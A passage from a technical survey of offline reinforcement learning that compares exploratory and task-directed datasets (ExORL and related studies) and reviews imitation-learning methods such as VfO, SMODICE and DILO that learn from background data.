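Santos and colleagues improved an algorithm with no pessimism by adding the missing state-action pairs to its data. In a small problem, a researcher can list those pairs. A robot has far too many to list, so researchers need a way of collecting data that is likely to include the important ones. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) argued that with varied enough data, an ordinary online algorithm can match or beat algorithms built for offline use.

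Existing benchmarks rarely tested this, because most of their data came from agents trained on the test task. Such data contain many good attempts at that task, and BC often does well on them. Yarats and colleagues instead collected their data before choosing a task.

### Collect, relabel, learn

Their procedure, ExORL, has three steps:

1. An exploration algorithm controls a simulated robot for a fixed number of runs. The dataset contains each state, action and next state, but no rewards.
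2. The researcher picks a task, computes its reward for every recorded step and adds the rewards to the dataset.
3. An offline algorithm learns a policy from the relabeled data, and the researcher tests that policy in the simulator.

The same recordings can therefore be used for several tasks by changing only the rewards. For example, Walker is a simulated two-legged robot whose tasks include standing, walking and running. A recorded time step in which it is upright and moving at walking speed earns the full reward for walking but much less for running.

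Yarats and colleagues compared nine ways of collecting data. One picked actions uniformly at random. The other eight were exploration algorithms, which train a policy online on an artificial reward that has nothing to do with any task. They fall into three families:

- Knowledge-based methods (ICM, Disagreement and RND) reward the agent for reaching states that a learned model predicts badly, which are usually unfamiliar ones.
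- Data-based methods (APT and ProtoRL) reward the agent for spreading its visits over the state space.
- Competence-based methods (DIAYN, SMM and APS) train a set of skills that differ from one another.

Each collector normally recorded 1 million steps, or 1,000 runs. BC, CRR, CQL, TD3+BC and TD3 then learned from the relabeled data. TD3 is an improved version of DDPG, designed for online training. It trains two value networks and uses the lower of their estimates, which reduces overestimation in general. Nothing in TD3 keeps its policy close to the recorded actions, so TD3+BC adds a term to do this. The reported scores are averages over ten training runs.

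### An online algorithm beats the offline ones

Yarats and colleagues found that plain TD3 usually did better than CQL, CRR and TD3+BC on the exploratory data for a cart swinging up a pole, the running robot Cheetah and a simulated robot arm called Jaco. On Walker, TD3 nearly solved both standing and walking from a single dataset, but running stayed further from the optimum.

Tuning may explain part of TD3's lead. Yarats and colleagues tuned the offline algorithms on data from an agent trained to make Cheetah run, not on exploratory data. For TD3+BC, they tried weights on the value estimates of up to 50 and chose 2.5. Higher weights make TD3+BC behave more like plain TD3, and one might have suited the exploratory data better. This explanation fits CQL less well, since it already ran with the weakest of the seven penalties they tried.

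They also compared exploratory data with task-directed data. For the task-directed dataset, they trained a TD3 agent online to make Walker stand and kept its replay data. They collected the exploratory dataset with ProtoRL. They then relabeled both datasets for standing, walking, running and flipping, and trained plain TD3 on each. Average performance over the four tasks was 106% better with the exploratory data.

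The 106% figure depends on the baseline. The agent that produced the task-directed data was trained on only one of the four tasks, and an agent learning to stand gains little from running or flipping. Plain TD3 is also a poor choice for narrow data. On the task-directed data, TD3+BC did best, and BC worked fairly well on the original task. The 106% therefore measures the advantage of broad data when the tasks are not known in advance. For a single known task, the advantage would be smaller or could disappear.

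The title's advice also needs a qualification, because getting the full benefit of switching from task-directed to exploratory data requires changing the algorithm from TD3+BC to TD3 by removing the behavior-cloning term.

### Why broad data can replace pessimism

In the example with places A to E, pessimism lowered the estimated value of the untried move to F without any evidence about F. Exploratory data would contain some moves to F. If the reward at F is 0, training on those moves pulls the estimate down toward 0. If the reward is 20, the algorithm can learn a better route, which a pessimistic algorithm would never take without those data. Yarats and colleagues suggested that their datasets reduce extrapolation and allow more stitching in this way, but they did not measure value estimates to check.

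*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2023) provides that evidence for a related kind of method. Zero-shot RL trains on data without rewards and must produce a policy as soon as somebody specifies a task. The method studied in the paper learns how often each of many policies would visit each later state, then combines those visits with the new reward to get action values. On ExORL's maze data, the method's value estimates rose as the datasets got smaller or less varied, even though its policies earned little.

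Removing every leftward action from one exploratory maze dataset left enough information to reach both goals, but the plain method overestimated the value of the missing actions and reached neither. A version with a penalty like CQL's reached both goals.

Pessimism helped less as the datasets grew. With 100,000 steps per dataset, the plain method averaged 99 out of 1,000 and the pessimistic version averaged 148. On the full datasets, they averaged 256 and 267. The choice of collector mattered much more at that size. The plain method scored 389 with RND's data, 269 with DIAYN's and 111 with random data.

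With 100,000 steps, CQL also beat plain TD3 on average across the four kinds of robot and maze. Yarats and colleagues had found TD3 best at every dataset size, but they varied the size only on Walker, with data from a single collector. TD3's advantage on small datasets therefore seems to depend on the task and the collector.

### Mixing in exploratory data

Few people can replace all their data with exploratory runs, so it matters how much a smaller amount helps. Yarats and colleagues mixed task-directed runs with exploratory runs from ProtoRL, keeping the total at 1 million steps. The task-directed runs came from agents trained to make Walker stand or Cheetah run forward. The new tasks were walking for Walker and running backward for Cheetah.

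With 25% exploratory data, TD3 did nearly as well on the new tasks as with 100%. On the original tasks, TD3 needed only a fairly small share of exploratory data to match TD3+BC trained on purely task-directed data. BC and TD3+BC made poor use of the mixtures because both are trained to stay close to the recorded behavior, much of which was unrelated to the task. These results come from two pairs of tasks on simple simulated robots, so they don't establish 25% as a general rule.

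The agent that collects the data can also be rewarded for both task success and exploration. Data collected this way transferred from standing to walking but clearly failed to transfer from running forward to running backward. Standing is part of walking, whereas running forward and running backward involve very different states. Adding separately collected exploratory runs worked better for the transfer between running directions.

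### How much to collect

Yarats and colleagues varied the size of the Walker datasets from 100,000 to 10 million steps. Results improved with more data for every collector and learning algorithm. DIAYN's data gave the best results at small sizes and ICM's at large ones. On the running task, the gains were flattening by 10 million steps, and performance was still below the optimum. Discarding the early part of the ICM data also lowered performance, even though a trained explorer had collected the later part. The early steps apparently supply coverage that the later ones lack.

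Theory helps explain why preparing for every task takes so many runs. Steier describes a protocol, introduced by Jin and colleagues in 2020, in which an agent first explores without rewards and must then be able to plan for any reward. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) proves that, ignoring logarithmic factors, about S·A·H³/ε² runs are enough if the reward will come from a limited set of candidates. For any reward, the bound is S²·A·H³/ε², which is 100 times as many runs when there are 100 states. The exponential lower bounds of Xiao and colleagues do not apply, because these agents adapt as they explore.

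More data does not always fix the problem. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) collected up to 1 billion steps for each of four difficult simulated tasks in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, including one in which a robot arm rearranges eight cubes. Scripts produced the data, for example by picking up and placing cubes at random. None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the eight cubes. Data from the same script were enough to solve versions with fewer cubes, so Park and colleagues do not attribute the failures to poor coverage. Algorithms that break a long task into shorter stretches did much better on the same data.

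### Exploration in the wrong places

On the Jaco arm, data collected with random actions beat data from all eight exploration algorithms. The exploration algorithms moved the arm to unusual positions outside its workspace, where it earned little reward, while random actions kept the hand near its starting point. On Cheetah, the exploration data contained too little fast running, and policies learned from it stayed well below the optimum. Rewarding novelty increases the range of states in a dataset, but many of those states may be useless for the task.

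Lambert, Wulfmeier and colleagues ran a similar study at the same time, *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They used 14 tasks, datasets of up to 5 million steps and a single offline algorithm, a variant of CRR, trained three times on each dataset. Half of the tasks were "Explore" versions, which have more restricted starting states and rarer rewards. The table shows median scores, out of 1,000, for six of the tasks with the largest datasets.

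| Task | Best reward-free collector | Random actions | Agent trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 978 | 943 | 986 |
| Catch a ball in a cup, Explore version | 965 | 0 | 975 |
| Turn an object with a finger, hard version | 977 | 544 | 978 |
| Reach a target, hard version | 782 | 428 | 752 |
| Walker, stand | 627 | 298 | 993 |
| Walker, walk | 456 | 147 | 980 |

The "best" column picks the best collector separately for each task, which nobody can do before knowing the task. Averaged over all the tasks, random actions came close to the curiosity-based methods. The collector that did best on average with the largest datasets scored 97 on walking, lower than random actions did.

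CRR may account for part of the shortfall in the Walker results, which look like a failure of exploration. Yarats and colleagues nearly solved standing and walking with a fifth of the data. They used different collectors, but they also trained with TD3, which beat CRR on exploratory data. Lambert and colleagues called for work to separate the algorithm's limits from the data's quality.

They also found that dataset size predicted performance better than average or total reward did. Their datasets ranged from 2,000 to 5 million steps, so size was bound to have a large effect. Reward could still matter a lot among datasets of similar size.

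### Harder tasks and learning from images

ExORL's robots have at most 55 state variables, and the algorithms receive them directly. Later studies with camera images or more complex tasks had more mixed results.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, tested DreamerV3 on 31 tasks. DreamerV3 learns a model of the environment and trains its policy inside that model. Policies trained offline on an online agent's replay data often performed worse than that agent. The offline policies drifted into states where the model's predictions were wrong. Using only the second half of the replay data, as a stand-in for expert data, made this worse.

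Pure exploration data helped on many tasks, and on some the offline agent matched an online agent trained on the task reward. But on two hard tasks, controlling a running four-legged robot from images and picking up and placing an object, agents trained on pure exploration data did much worse than agents trained on task-directed data. Much of the exploration was irrelevant to the task. On the running task, a collector that weighted the task reward and an exploration bonus equally produced better data than one that used only the task reward.

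The offline agent also recovered the online agent's performance with 10% self-collected data. A version that collected data only when its model was making unusually large errors needed under 6% on average. This is no longer purely offline, but it suggests that a small amount of data from the states the agent reaches can help more than a lot of general exploration.

Poor exploratory behavior causes another difficulty. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) trained six algorithms to reach goals in mazes with a simulated four-legged robot. None of the data were collected by aiming for the test goals. The "navigate" data come from a noisy expert that walks to random goals, and the "stitch" data contain only short walks. The "explore" data come from a robot that changes to a random direction every ten steps, with a lot of noise added to its actions. The table gives the success rate, in percent,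 of the best algorithm for each dataset.

| Maze and input | Navigate | Stitch | Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, state variables | 96 | 94 | 37 |
| Large, state variables | 91 | 67 | 10 |
| Medium, images | 94 | 87 | 0 |
| Large, images | 84 | 28 | 0 |

The explore data cover the mazes well, but they lack the long walks the robot needs, and the individual movements are poor. Data from purposeful behavior toward varied goals gave much better results. The six algorithms did not include a plain online method such as TD3, so the zero scores do not rule out that another algorithm could learn from the explore data.

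Some algorithms can make up for missing coverage. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) objected in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* that ExORL compared only exploratory and task-directed data, without isolating which properties of the data mattered. They made 23 datasets for simple navigation tasks with images as input. In one task, an agent had to get from one room to another through a door. With good data, six methods succeeded in 80% to 100% of attempts. When none of the recorded runs went through the door, the success rates of five methods fell to between 8% and 34%, while the sixth, HILP, still succeeded every time.

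HILP learns a representation of states in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them, and a policy that can move in any direction in that representation. This evidently let it generalize across the gap in the data. If the door had been locked, the recordings might have looked the same, and HILP would have generalized incorrectly.

Useful movements are a tiny fraction of what a complex body can do, so researchers have often used recordings of human movement to guide exploration toward them. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) combines reward-free training on a simulated humanoid with imitation of motion-capture recordings, and this outperformed purely reward-free methods. *BFM-Zero* (2025), which brought the approach to a real humanoid robot, reports that the range and quality of the robot's behavior depend on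 the motions used in training.

### What relabeling assumes

Relabeling works only if the researcher can compute the new reward from the recorded data. This is easy in a simulator, where the full state is available, and in goal-reaching tasks, where the reward can be 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere.

Outside simulators, the dataset may lack the information needed to compute a new reward. Steier gives the example of reanalyzing clinical trial data for outcomes that the trial did not originally target, which is possible only if the trial measured them. If nobody recorded how much pain the patients were in, no later calculation can produce a reward for reducing it. For a robot that folds laundry, the images may show whether it succeeded, but a person or a trained model has to judge each one.

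Reward labels then become scarce. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) studies how to choose which rewards to label when feedback is limited. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) tests such choices on existing datasets with their rewards removed, including about 200,000 steps of HalfCheetah replay data and millions of steps from mazes. Another approach trains a reward model on the labeled part of the data and applies it to the rest. This is harder with exploratory data, which contain many states unlike the labeled ones. If the model overrates a state, it can mislead the policy, just as overrating an action can.

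### Exploring with real machines

In a simulator, 1 million exploratory steps are easy to collect. On a real robot that receives 20 commands a second, they would take about 14 hours without a break. Ten million steps would take almost six days, and a billion about 19 months. If each run lasts 1,000 steps, collecting 10 million also requires resetting the robot 10,000 times. Sobal and colleagues note that OpenAI's robot hand, which learned to handle a Rubik's cube, needed the equivalent of 100 years of experience.

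Exploratory collection can also damage equipment. A collector that earns reward for reaching unfamiliar states is rewarded for throwing a robot down the stairs until that outcome becomes familiar. Jeen and colleagues warn that running such collectors on real systems can be slow, costly or dangerous, so they looked for ways to use the historical records that organizations already have. These records are usually smaller and less varied, because the controllers that produced them were performing a task rather than exploring, and pessimism helps most on such data.

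Better targeting can reduce the amount of exploration needed. In *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) argue against fully separating collection from learning, which is ExORL's approach. Their collector gathers data where the learner's value estimates are most uncertain, and it needs less data than collectors that ignore the learner. But the resulting dataset is tailored to one learning algorithm and may suit others less well.

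An agent can also explore once its policy is in use. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a two-armed bandit and a dataset that covers only one arm, whose average reward is 0.5. Over 100 pulls, an agent that sticks to the known arm collects a total reward of about 50. An agent that first tries the other arm ten times collects about 3 less if that arm averages 0.2 and it switches back, but about 30 more if the arm averages 0.8 and it stays. The paper's method, NEUBAY, trains a policy on many models that fit the data, so that the policy learns to test its options and adapt. Across 33 offline datasets, NEUBAY was competitive with leading pessimistic methods, and it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data of moderate coverage. However, the agent explores in the real task,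 where some mistakes cannot be undone.

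## Experiments on background data in imitation learning

An agent that imitates an expert from recordings without actions relies on background data to learn what its own actions do. Bloesch and colleagues studied how the composition of those data affects which algorithms succeed.

### Learning values without the expert's actions

Their own method, Value learning from Observations (VfO), has three steps:

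1. Give a reward of 1 to every transition in the expert dataset and 0 to every transition in the background dataset. A second version trains a classifier to tell expert states from background states and uses its score, between 0 and 1, as the reward.
2. Train a state-value function V on batches drawn half from the expert data and half from the background data.
3. Clone the background actions, giving more weight to those that led to better states than V predicted.

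For a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the value function minimizes the average of

(r + γ·V(s′) − V(s))²

and the policy π minimizes the average, over the background data only, of

−exp((r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)) / λ) · log π(a | s)

The expression r + γ·V(s′) − V(s) is the advantage of the recorded action. The temperature λ sets how strongly the policy favors actions with a high advantage. The value loss contains no maximum over actions, so the method avoids the overestimation that makes ordinary Q-learning fail offline.

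In the version with rewards of 1 and 0, V estimates how much of the agent's future will look like the expert's, as a discounted sum of the probabilities that each later state comes from the expert data. With γ = 0.99, it can't exceed 100. Suppose the background data contain two actions in the same state, one leading to a state worth 60 and the other to a state worth 58. Their advantages differ by 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. With λ = 1, which Bloesch and colleagues used for walking robots, the policy gives the better action about seven times as much weight. With λ = 0.1, which they used for robot arms, the same difference would leave the worse action with almost no weight.

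A value function over actions, Q(s, a), would not work here because training it requires actions, and the expert data, which contain all the rewards of 1, have none. Only the background transitions would be left, all with a reward of 0, so a function that outputs 0 everywhere would fit them perfectly. With the classifier's scores, the background rewards are not all zero, but they can be very small. Training V does not require actions, so it can also use the expert data.

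The lack of expert actions seems to have hurt performance only slightly. When Bloesch and colleagues gave a similar method the expert's actions as well, it improved on the background data by about the same amount.

### Earlier methods and the data behind their scores

The labels of 1 and 0 come from *SQIL* (2019), an online method that rewards demonstrations with 1 and the agent's own new experience with 0. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) introduced ORIL, which trains a classifier on offline data, uses its scores as rewards, and then runs offline RL. Plain labels of 1 and 0 did much worse than ORIL in the paper's tests with a simulated robot arm. On a task called Slide, they led to a return of 58, compared with 214 for ORIL and 312 for the same offline RL algorithm with true rewards. The arm learned from camera images,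 where a network can memorize the few expert frames. This may be why the labels did better in VfO's tests, where the robot's state was a short list of numbers.

Three later methods try to make the learner visit the same states as the expert, about as often as the expert does. *DemoDICE*, by Kim, Seo and colleagues, combines expert demonstrations with imperfect ones. According to *CEIL* (2023), it minimizes the sum of two terms, which measure how far the learner's distribution of state-action pairs is from the expert's and from the background data's. The second term is a form of pessimism. It can do harm when the background data are very poor, according to *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching*, which proposes a looser constraint. *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) lists DemoDICE's three training stages as training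 a classifier for a reward, fitting a value function to that reward, and weighted cloning.

SMODICE does the same with states alone, so it doesn't need the expert's actions. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*, define its reward as

R(s) = log(expert's frequency of s / background frequency of s)

A state that makes up 1% of the expert's steps and 0.2% of the background steps has a reward of log 5, or about 1.6. If the percentages are reversed, the reward is about −1.6. The derivation assumes that the background data contain every state the expert visits, though Ma and colleagues say the method doesn't need this in practice.

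*A Dual Approach to Imitation Learning from Observations with Offline Datasets* (Sikchi, Chuck and colleagues, 2024) introduces DILO, which doesn't use the classifier, whose errors can build up during value learning. DILO learns a value for each pair of consecutive states, based on how far moving from the first to the second takes the agent from the expert's behavior in the long run. The policy then clones the background actions, giving more weight to better moves.

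The standard tests for these methods dilute expert runs with poor ones. Ma and colleagues mixed up to 200 expert runs into about a million random transitions. For Hopper, the background data included 193,430 expert steps with their actions, or 16% of the total. The learner's separate expert dataset was a single run without actions. Sikchi and colleagues used the same setup and added harder versions with only 30 expert runs, or with medium data in place of random data.

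Ma and colleagues considered this mixture challenging because the algorithm has to distinguish the expert's steps from the rest. To check that SMODICE succeeded by doing this, they replaced its reward with zero everywhere. It then put much less weight on the expert's steps and performed much worse.

In the original ORIL experiments, Żołna and colleagues took 8,000 logged runs per robot-arm task, about a quarter of them successful, and moved roughly one in sixteen of the successes into the expert dataset. The remaining runs varied in quality but still included many more successes than the expert dataset did.

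### One imperfect policy at a time

Bloesch and colleagues designed their self-improvement benchmark, SIBench, to resemble the data an agent would collect by itself, without ready-made expert runs. For each task, they cloned separate policies from 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 expert demonstrations, or as many as the task had. They ran each policy for 1,000 episodes and kept those episodes as a separate background dataset.

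The experiments used four walking or running robots from D4RL (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d) and three robot-arm tasks from Robomimic, a benchmark with human demonstrations. The weakest policies mostly visit states unlike the expert's, while the strongest cover the expert's states well. For comparison, Bloesch and colleagues made bimodal datasets for the D4RL robots, ranging in stages from 1,000 random runs to 1,000 expert runs.

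Each algorithm was scored by how much its policy's return exceeded the average return of the background data, so that it got no credit for good data. In an earlier test by Sikchi and colleagues, DILO lifted an object in 97% of attempts with background data from several human operators. The comparison did not include a policy cloned from that data, so it's unclear how much of the success cloning alone would have achieved.

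Even the weakest policy in SIBench learned from one expert demonstration that included actions, which gives it an advantage over an agent that has only videos.

### The ranking reverses

On the bimodal data, SMODICE and DILO did much better than the background data's average, especially when few of the runs came from the expert. DILO usually matched the expert once 200 of the 1,000 runs were expert runs. VfO did worse on the bimodal data than BC trained on the background data.

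On SIBench the order was reversed. SMODICE and DILO only occasionally improved on the data, while VfO improved on it at most quality levels for Ant and HalfCheetah. On those two tasks, VfO also came close to advantage-weighted regression (AWR), an offline RL method that Bloesch and colleagues trained on the same background data with the true rewards. On Walker2d the classifier version of VfO matched AWR, and the version with 1 and 0 did worse. All the methods did poorly on Hopper.

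On the robot arms, the version of VfO with 1 and 0 improved on most datasets and did at least as well as AWR, while SMODICE, DILO and the classifier version of VfO did not improve. With camera images, AWR and the simpler version of VfO made some progress on one task, lifting an object.

Bloesch and colleagues reimplemented SMODICE and DILO, and left out two of SMODICE's regularization terms. Flaws in the reimplementations could therefore explain the SIBench scores, although the reimplemented methods still do very well on bimodal data. The researchers suspect, but did not test directly, that the two methods get only a weak training signal when good and bad runs pass through many of the same states, as they normally do in SIBench.

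### Sorting runs and improving on them

They argue that the reversal occurs because bimodal background data already contain complete expert runs with actions, so an algorithm only has to find those runs and clone them. A SIBench dataset from a weak policy may contain no good run, in which case the algorithm has to pick out the better actions from flawed runs.

Average return does not distinguish a dataset that mixes expert and random runs from one collected by a single poor policy. If 200 of 1,000 runs are expert and the rest are random, the average return is about a fifth of the way from random to expert, and a single poor policy could produce the same average. The mixed dataset contains complete examples of the task, while the poor policy's runs may never get past the first few steps.

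Filtering is hardest where the good and bad runs start to separate. At the start of a run, the robot is in nearly the same pose whether an expert or a random policy controls it, and 800 of the 1,000 first actions come from the random policy. If the learned policy weights the expert's actions seven times as heavily, as in the earlier example, it will act like the random policy 36% of the time. Halving the temperature λ would cut that to about 7%, but Bloesch and colleagues found that lower temperatures made training unstable. They attribute VfO's weakness on bimodal data to values that differ too little between good and bad actions.

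BC probably also beat the average of the bimodal data for a simpler reason, which is that most of the steps in the data came from the expert. In Hopper, a random policy falls over after a couple of dozen steps, while an expert run lasts about 1,000, so over 90% of the steps in a mixture of 800 random runs and 200 expert runs are expert steps. Ma and colleagues instead fixed the number of random steps in their mixture, and only 16% of its steps were expert. On a similar mixture, Sikchi and colleagues found that BC scored 6 on Hopper, where the expert scored 111.

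Their own results already showed that distribution matching has a smaller advantage when the background data is better and there are fewer expert runs. With medium data and 30 expert runs, DILO clearly beat BC on the full dataset only on HalfCheetah (75 to 42). It scored slightly lower than BC on Hopper and Walker2d, and the difference on Ant was within the noise.

### Twenty rounds of practice

Bloesch and colleagues tested whether SIBench predicts what happens when an agent learns from its own runs. They trained a policy on a poor starting dataset, ran it for 1,000 episodes, trained the next policy with those episodes as background data, and repeated this for 20 rounds. The expert's recordings showed the agent what to aim for, and its own runs supplied actions in the states it reached, which theory suggests are the states that matter.

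The version of VfO with 1 and 0 improved steadily on Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d and was still improving after 20 rounds. It clearly outperformed BC, SMODICE, DILO and a method that guesses the expert's missing actions, and it did about as well as AWR. On Hopper it leveled off at a return between 1,500 and 2,000, which is roughly half of the expert's return and about where its improvement on SIBench's Hopper data fell to zero. Improvement has to stop there, because once a dataset produces a policy no better than the one that collected it, the next dataset will be no better either.

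Results on the robot arms were mixed. VfO did well on two of the three tasks, and it improved when its starting data was of a quality that had also led to improvement on SIBench. The benchmark was therefore a good guide to the loop for this method, although the evidence that the points where improvement stalled match comes from a single robot.

The loop also takes a long time to run. Twenty rounds of 1,000 episodes can amount to 20 million steps for a walking robot, or almost 12 days at 20 commands a second, although nobody has to give demonstrations during that time.

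VfO sometimes matched or beat AWR on the robot arms even though AWR had the true rewards, so AWR's scores are not an upper limit for imitation. The rewards there are sparse and don't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, whereas the expert's recordings show intermediate states worth reaching. AWR is also just one offline RL algorithm, and another might have learned more from the same data. Matching AWR is therefore a good result for VfO, but it doesn't show that VfO learned everything it could from the data.

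### Background data with no expert runs

*Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (Qu, Li and Zhang, 2026), a later paper by a separate group, compared distribution matching with other methods on six kinds of background data, two of which had no expert runs. The table shows D4RL scores averaged over the same four robots. The expert averaged about 109. BC here is a diffusion model, a kind of generative network, trained to reproduce the background runs.

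| Background data | BC | SMODICE | DILO | IOSTOM | TGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random and 200 expert runs | 3 | 103 | 107 | 109 | 110 |
| Random and 30 expert runs | 2 | 28 | 90 | 100 | 103 |
| Medium and 200 expert runs | 59 | 72 | 98 | 109 | 112 |
| Medium and 30 expert runs | 60 | 64 | 67 | 97 | 106 |
| Medium only | 60 | 65 | 63 | 67 | 81 |
| Half medium, half random | 9 | 60 | 52 | 47 | 74 |

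IOSTOM is a newer distribution-matching method, and TGE is the method Qu and colleagues propose. On random data with 200 expert runs, BC scored 3 and the other methods scored over 100, so the score depended almost entirely on the algorithm. On medium data alone, SMODICE and DILO scored only 3 to 5 points more than BC, which fits the SIBench results. With half medium and half random data, SMODICE scored 60, close to its 65 on medium data alone. It apparently identified the medium half but did not perform much better than that data.

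Qu and colleagues also trained an offline RL algorithm with the same reward for every step, so it had no information about the expert. On medium data it averaged 68, slightly more than SMODICE or DILO. With TGE's reward instead, it averaged 81. On random data with 30 expert runs, it averaged 36 with the constant reward and 99 with TGE's. Information about the expert helps far more when the background data contains expert runs.

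TGE's reward falls gradually as a stretch of a background run becomes less like the expert's. It is about −log(1 + d), where d is the distance to similar stretches of the expert's run, measured in the internal representation of a diffusion model. This distance still ranks states when the background data barely overlap with the expert's, whereas a ratio of frequencies gives little guidance because nearly every state looks equally unlike the expert's. But the distance can mislead. When the background data for opening a door with a robot hand came mostly from cloned policies, TGE scored 11 and DILO 101. Qu and colleagues suggest that a failed attempt can look much like a successful one at the same phase of the task.

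### What the older rankings measured

The earlier benchmarks reliably show how well a method finds a few good runs among many poor ones. That skill is useful to a company whose logs include some competent attempts at the task. It does not predict which method will improve on an agent's own runs, so the findings that DILO beats SMODICE and that SMODICE beats ORIL should not be assumed to hold there.

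Even on the older benchmarks, the rankings are less certain than they appear. On Walker2d with random data and 30 expert runs, SMODICE scored 107 in tests by Sikchi and colleagues but 17 in tests by Qu and colleagues, with nominally the same data. With medium data and 200 expert runs, it scored 3 in the Sikchi tests and 70 in the Qu tests. These gaps are as large as many of the differences between methods. Bloesch and colleagues and Qu and colleagues each introduced new test data along with a method that does well on them, so tests by researchers who aren't proposing a method would be more convincing.

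*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) still follows the older convention, defining the background data as a mixture of expert-like, suboptimal and random behavior that contains the expert dataset. Other recent work has moved away from random data. In *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), the poor demonstrations come from an early stage of a policy's training and make up at least half of the data. According to the paper, classifiers become unreliable in this setting if their training objective assumes that most demonstrations are good.

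### Play, failed attempts and the robot's own trials

Background data can also come from people. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Scalise and colleagues, 2025) used poor or failed demonstrations and undirected play, in which a person moves objects around without completing a task. The expert demonstrations started from a narrower range of object positions than the tests did. Play is useful here because it shows how to bring an object back to a position from which the expert's behavior works.

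Here the expert's actions are known, so a Q-function can be trained on rewards of 1 for expert steps and 0 for the rest. Standard offline RL with these rewards often failed because two runs almost never pass through exactly the same state when states are continuous, and the policy considered too few actions to move from one run to another. Huang and colleagues' method, RISE, also lets the policy consider actions recorded in similar states. The table gives success rates in percent. ILID picks out useful parts of the background runs and clones them, and IDQL is the offline RL algorithm on which RISE is based.

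| Task | Background data | BC, expert data | BC, all data | ILID | IDQL | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece assembly, simulated | Play | 14.7 | 2.0 | 43.3 | 16.3 | 70.7 |
| Lampshade, real robot | Play | 17.5 | 45.0 | 57.5 | 10.0 | 82.5 |
| Mug cleanup, simulated | Poor or failed attempts | 31.3 | 32.7 | 24.7 | 36.7 | 40.7 |
| Furniture leg, real robot | Poor or failed attempts | 25.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |

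On piece assembly, RISE and IDQL had the same data and rewards, so the algorithm accounts for the 54-point gap between them. The play data mattered too, since BC trained on the expert's demonstrations alone succeeded in only 14.7% of attempts. Filtering helped a lot with play data but little or not at all with poor and failed attempts, which contain less behavior worth copying in full.

Huang and colleagues also ran RISE in a short loop, adding the robot's successful runs to the expert data and its failures to the background data after each round. The success rate rose from 26.3% to 42.7% and then 49.0% on piece assembly, and from 20% to 55% and then 60% on the real lampshade task. Most of the gain came in the first round. Unlike VfO's loop, this one needs someone to judge whether each run succeeded.

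In some settings, the expert and background data did not overlap even when RISE treated similar states as interchangeable. Huang and colleagues could not predict which sources of data would help, and they left that question to future work.

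## Experiments that separate the algorithm's effect from the data's

To separate the algorithm's effect on performance from the data's, researchers train different algorithms on the same recordings, or train one algorithm on more or different recordings. Datasets with a few good runs among many poor ones are a useful test of algorithms, because the good behavior is already in the data.

### Good runs that the average hides

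Many pessimistic methods look for the policy that maximizes

estimated return − α × (average penalty for departing from the recorded actions)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The average covers every recorded step, so the policy pays as much for departing from a bad action as for departing from a good one. Hong, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, found that when poor runs dominate a dataset, leading algorithms of this kind barely improve on the average recorded return.

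Suppose that 99 of the recorded actions in one state were 0 and one was 1, and that the estimated value rises linearly by 1 from action 0 to action 1. If the penalty is the squared distance from the recorded action, multiplied by α = 2.5, the policy settles on 0.21, because the average recorded action is 0.01 and the value estimate moves the policy only 0.2 above that average. If half of the recorded actions had been 1, the policy would settle on 0.7.

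If 99 runs return 0 and one returns 100, the average is 1, the same as for 100 runs that each return 1. Hong and colleagues therefore measure the spread above the mean:

RPSV = average over all runs of max(return − average return, 0)²

Only the good run contributes here, so the RPSV is 99²/100, or about 98. For the 100 identical runs it is 0. A high RPSV means that the data contain much better behavior than TQ, the rescaled average return, indicates, but it does not measure how hard that behavior is to learn. With 50 good runs the RPSV would be 1,250, although they are much easier to learn from than one.

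### Weighting single steps

Hong and colleagues' remedy, density-ratio weighting, imitates the dataset that a better policy would have collected. Each recorded step gets a weight:

w(s, a) = (share of the step in the better dataset) / (its share in the real dataset)

In the example with 99 bad actions and one good one, making the good action half of the samples takes a weight of 50 for it and about 0.5 for each of the others. The better dataset isn't available, so the algorithm searches for the weights that maximize the average of w(s, a) · r over the recorded steps.

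With no other condition, the weights would pile up on the most rewarding steps, such as the last one before a goal, even if no policy could take them that often. The weights therefore have to satisfy a flow constraint:

w(s′) = sum over (s, a) of T(s′ | s, a) · w(s, a)

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and w(s′) is the weight of the state s′. A state can then have a high weight only if the steps leading into it do too. Recordings rarely cover enough states to enforce this exactly, so two neural networks learn the weights by maximizing the average of

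w(s, a) · r − λF · (w(s′) − w(s, a))² − λK · w(s, a) · log w(s, a)

The λF term penalizes a step whose weight differs from that of the state it leads to. The λK term penalizes uneven weights, so that they don't concentrate on a few rare steps. In the example, this penalty (before multiplying by λK) is 1.6 if the good action gets half of the total weight and 4.6 if it gets all of it. The offline RL algorithm trains as usual, except that each step's weight multiplies its contribution to the training loss.

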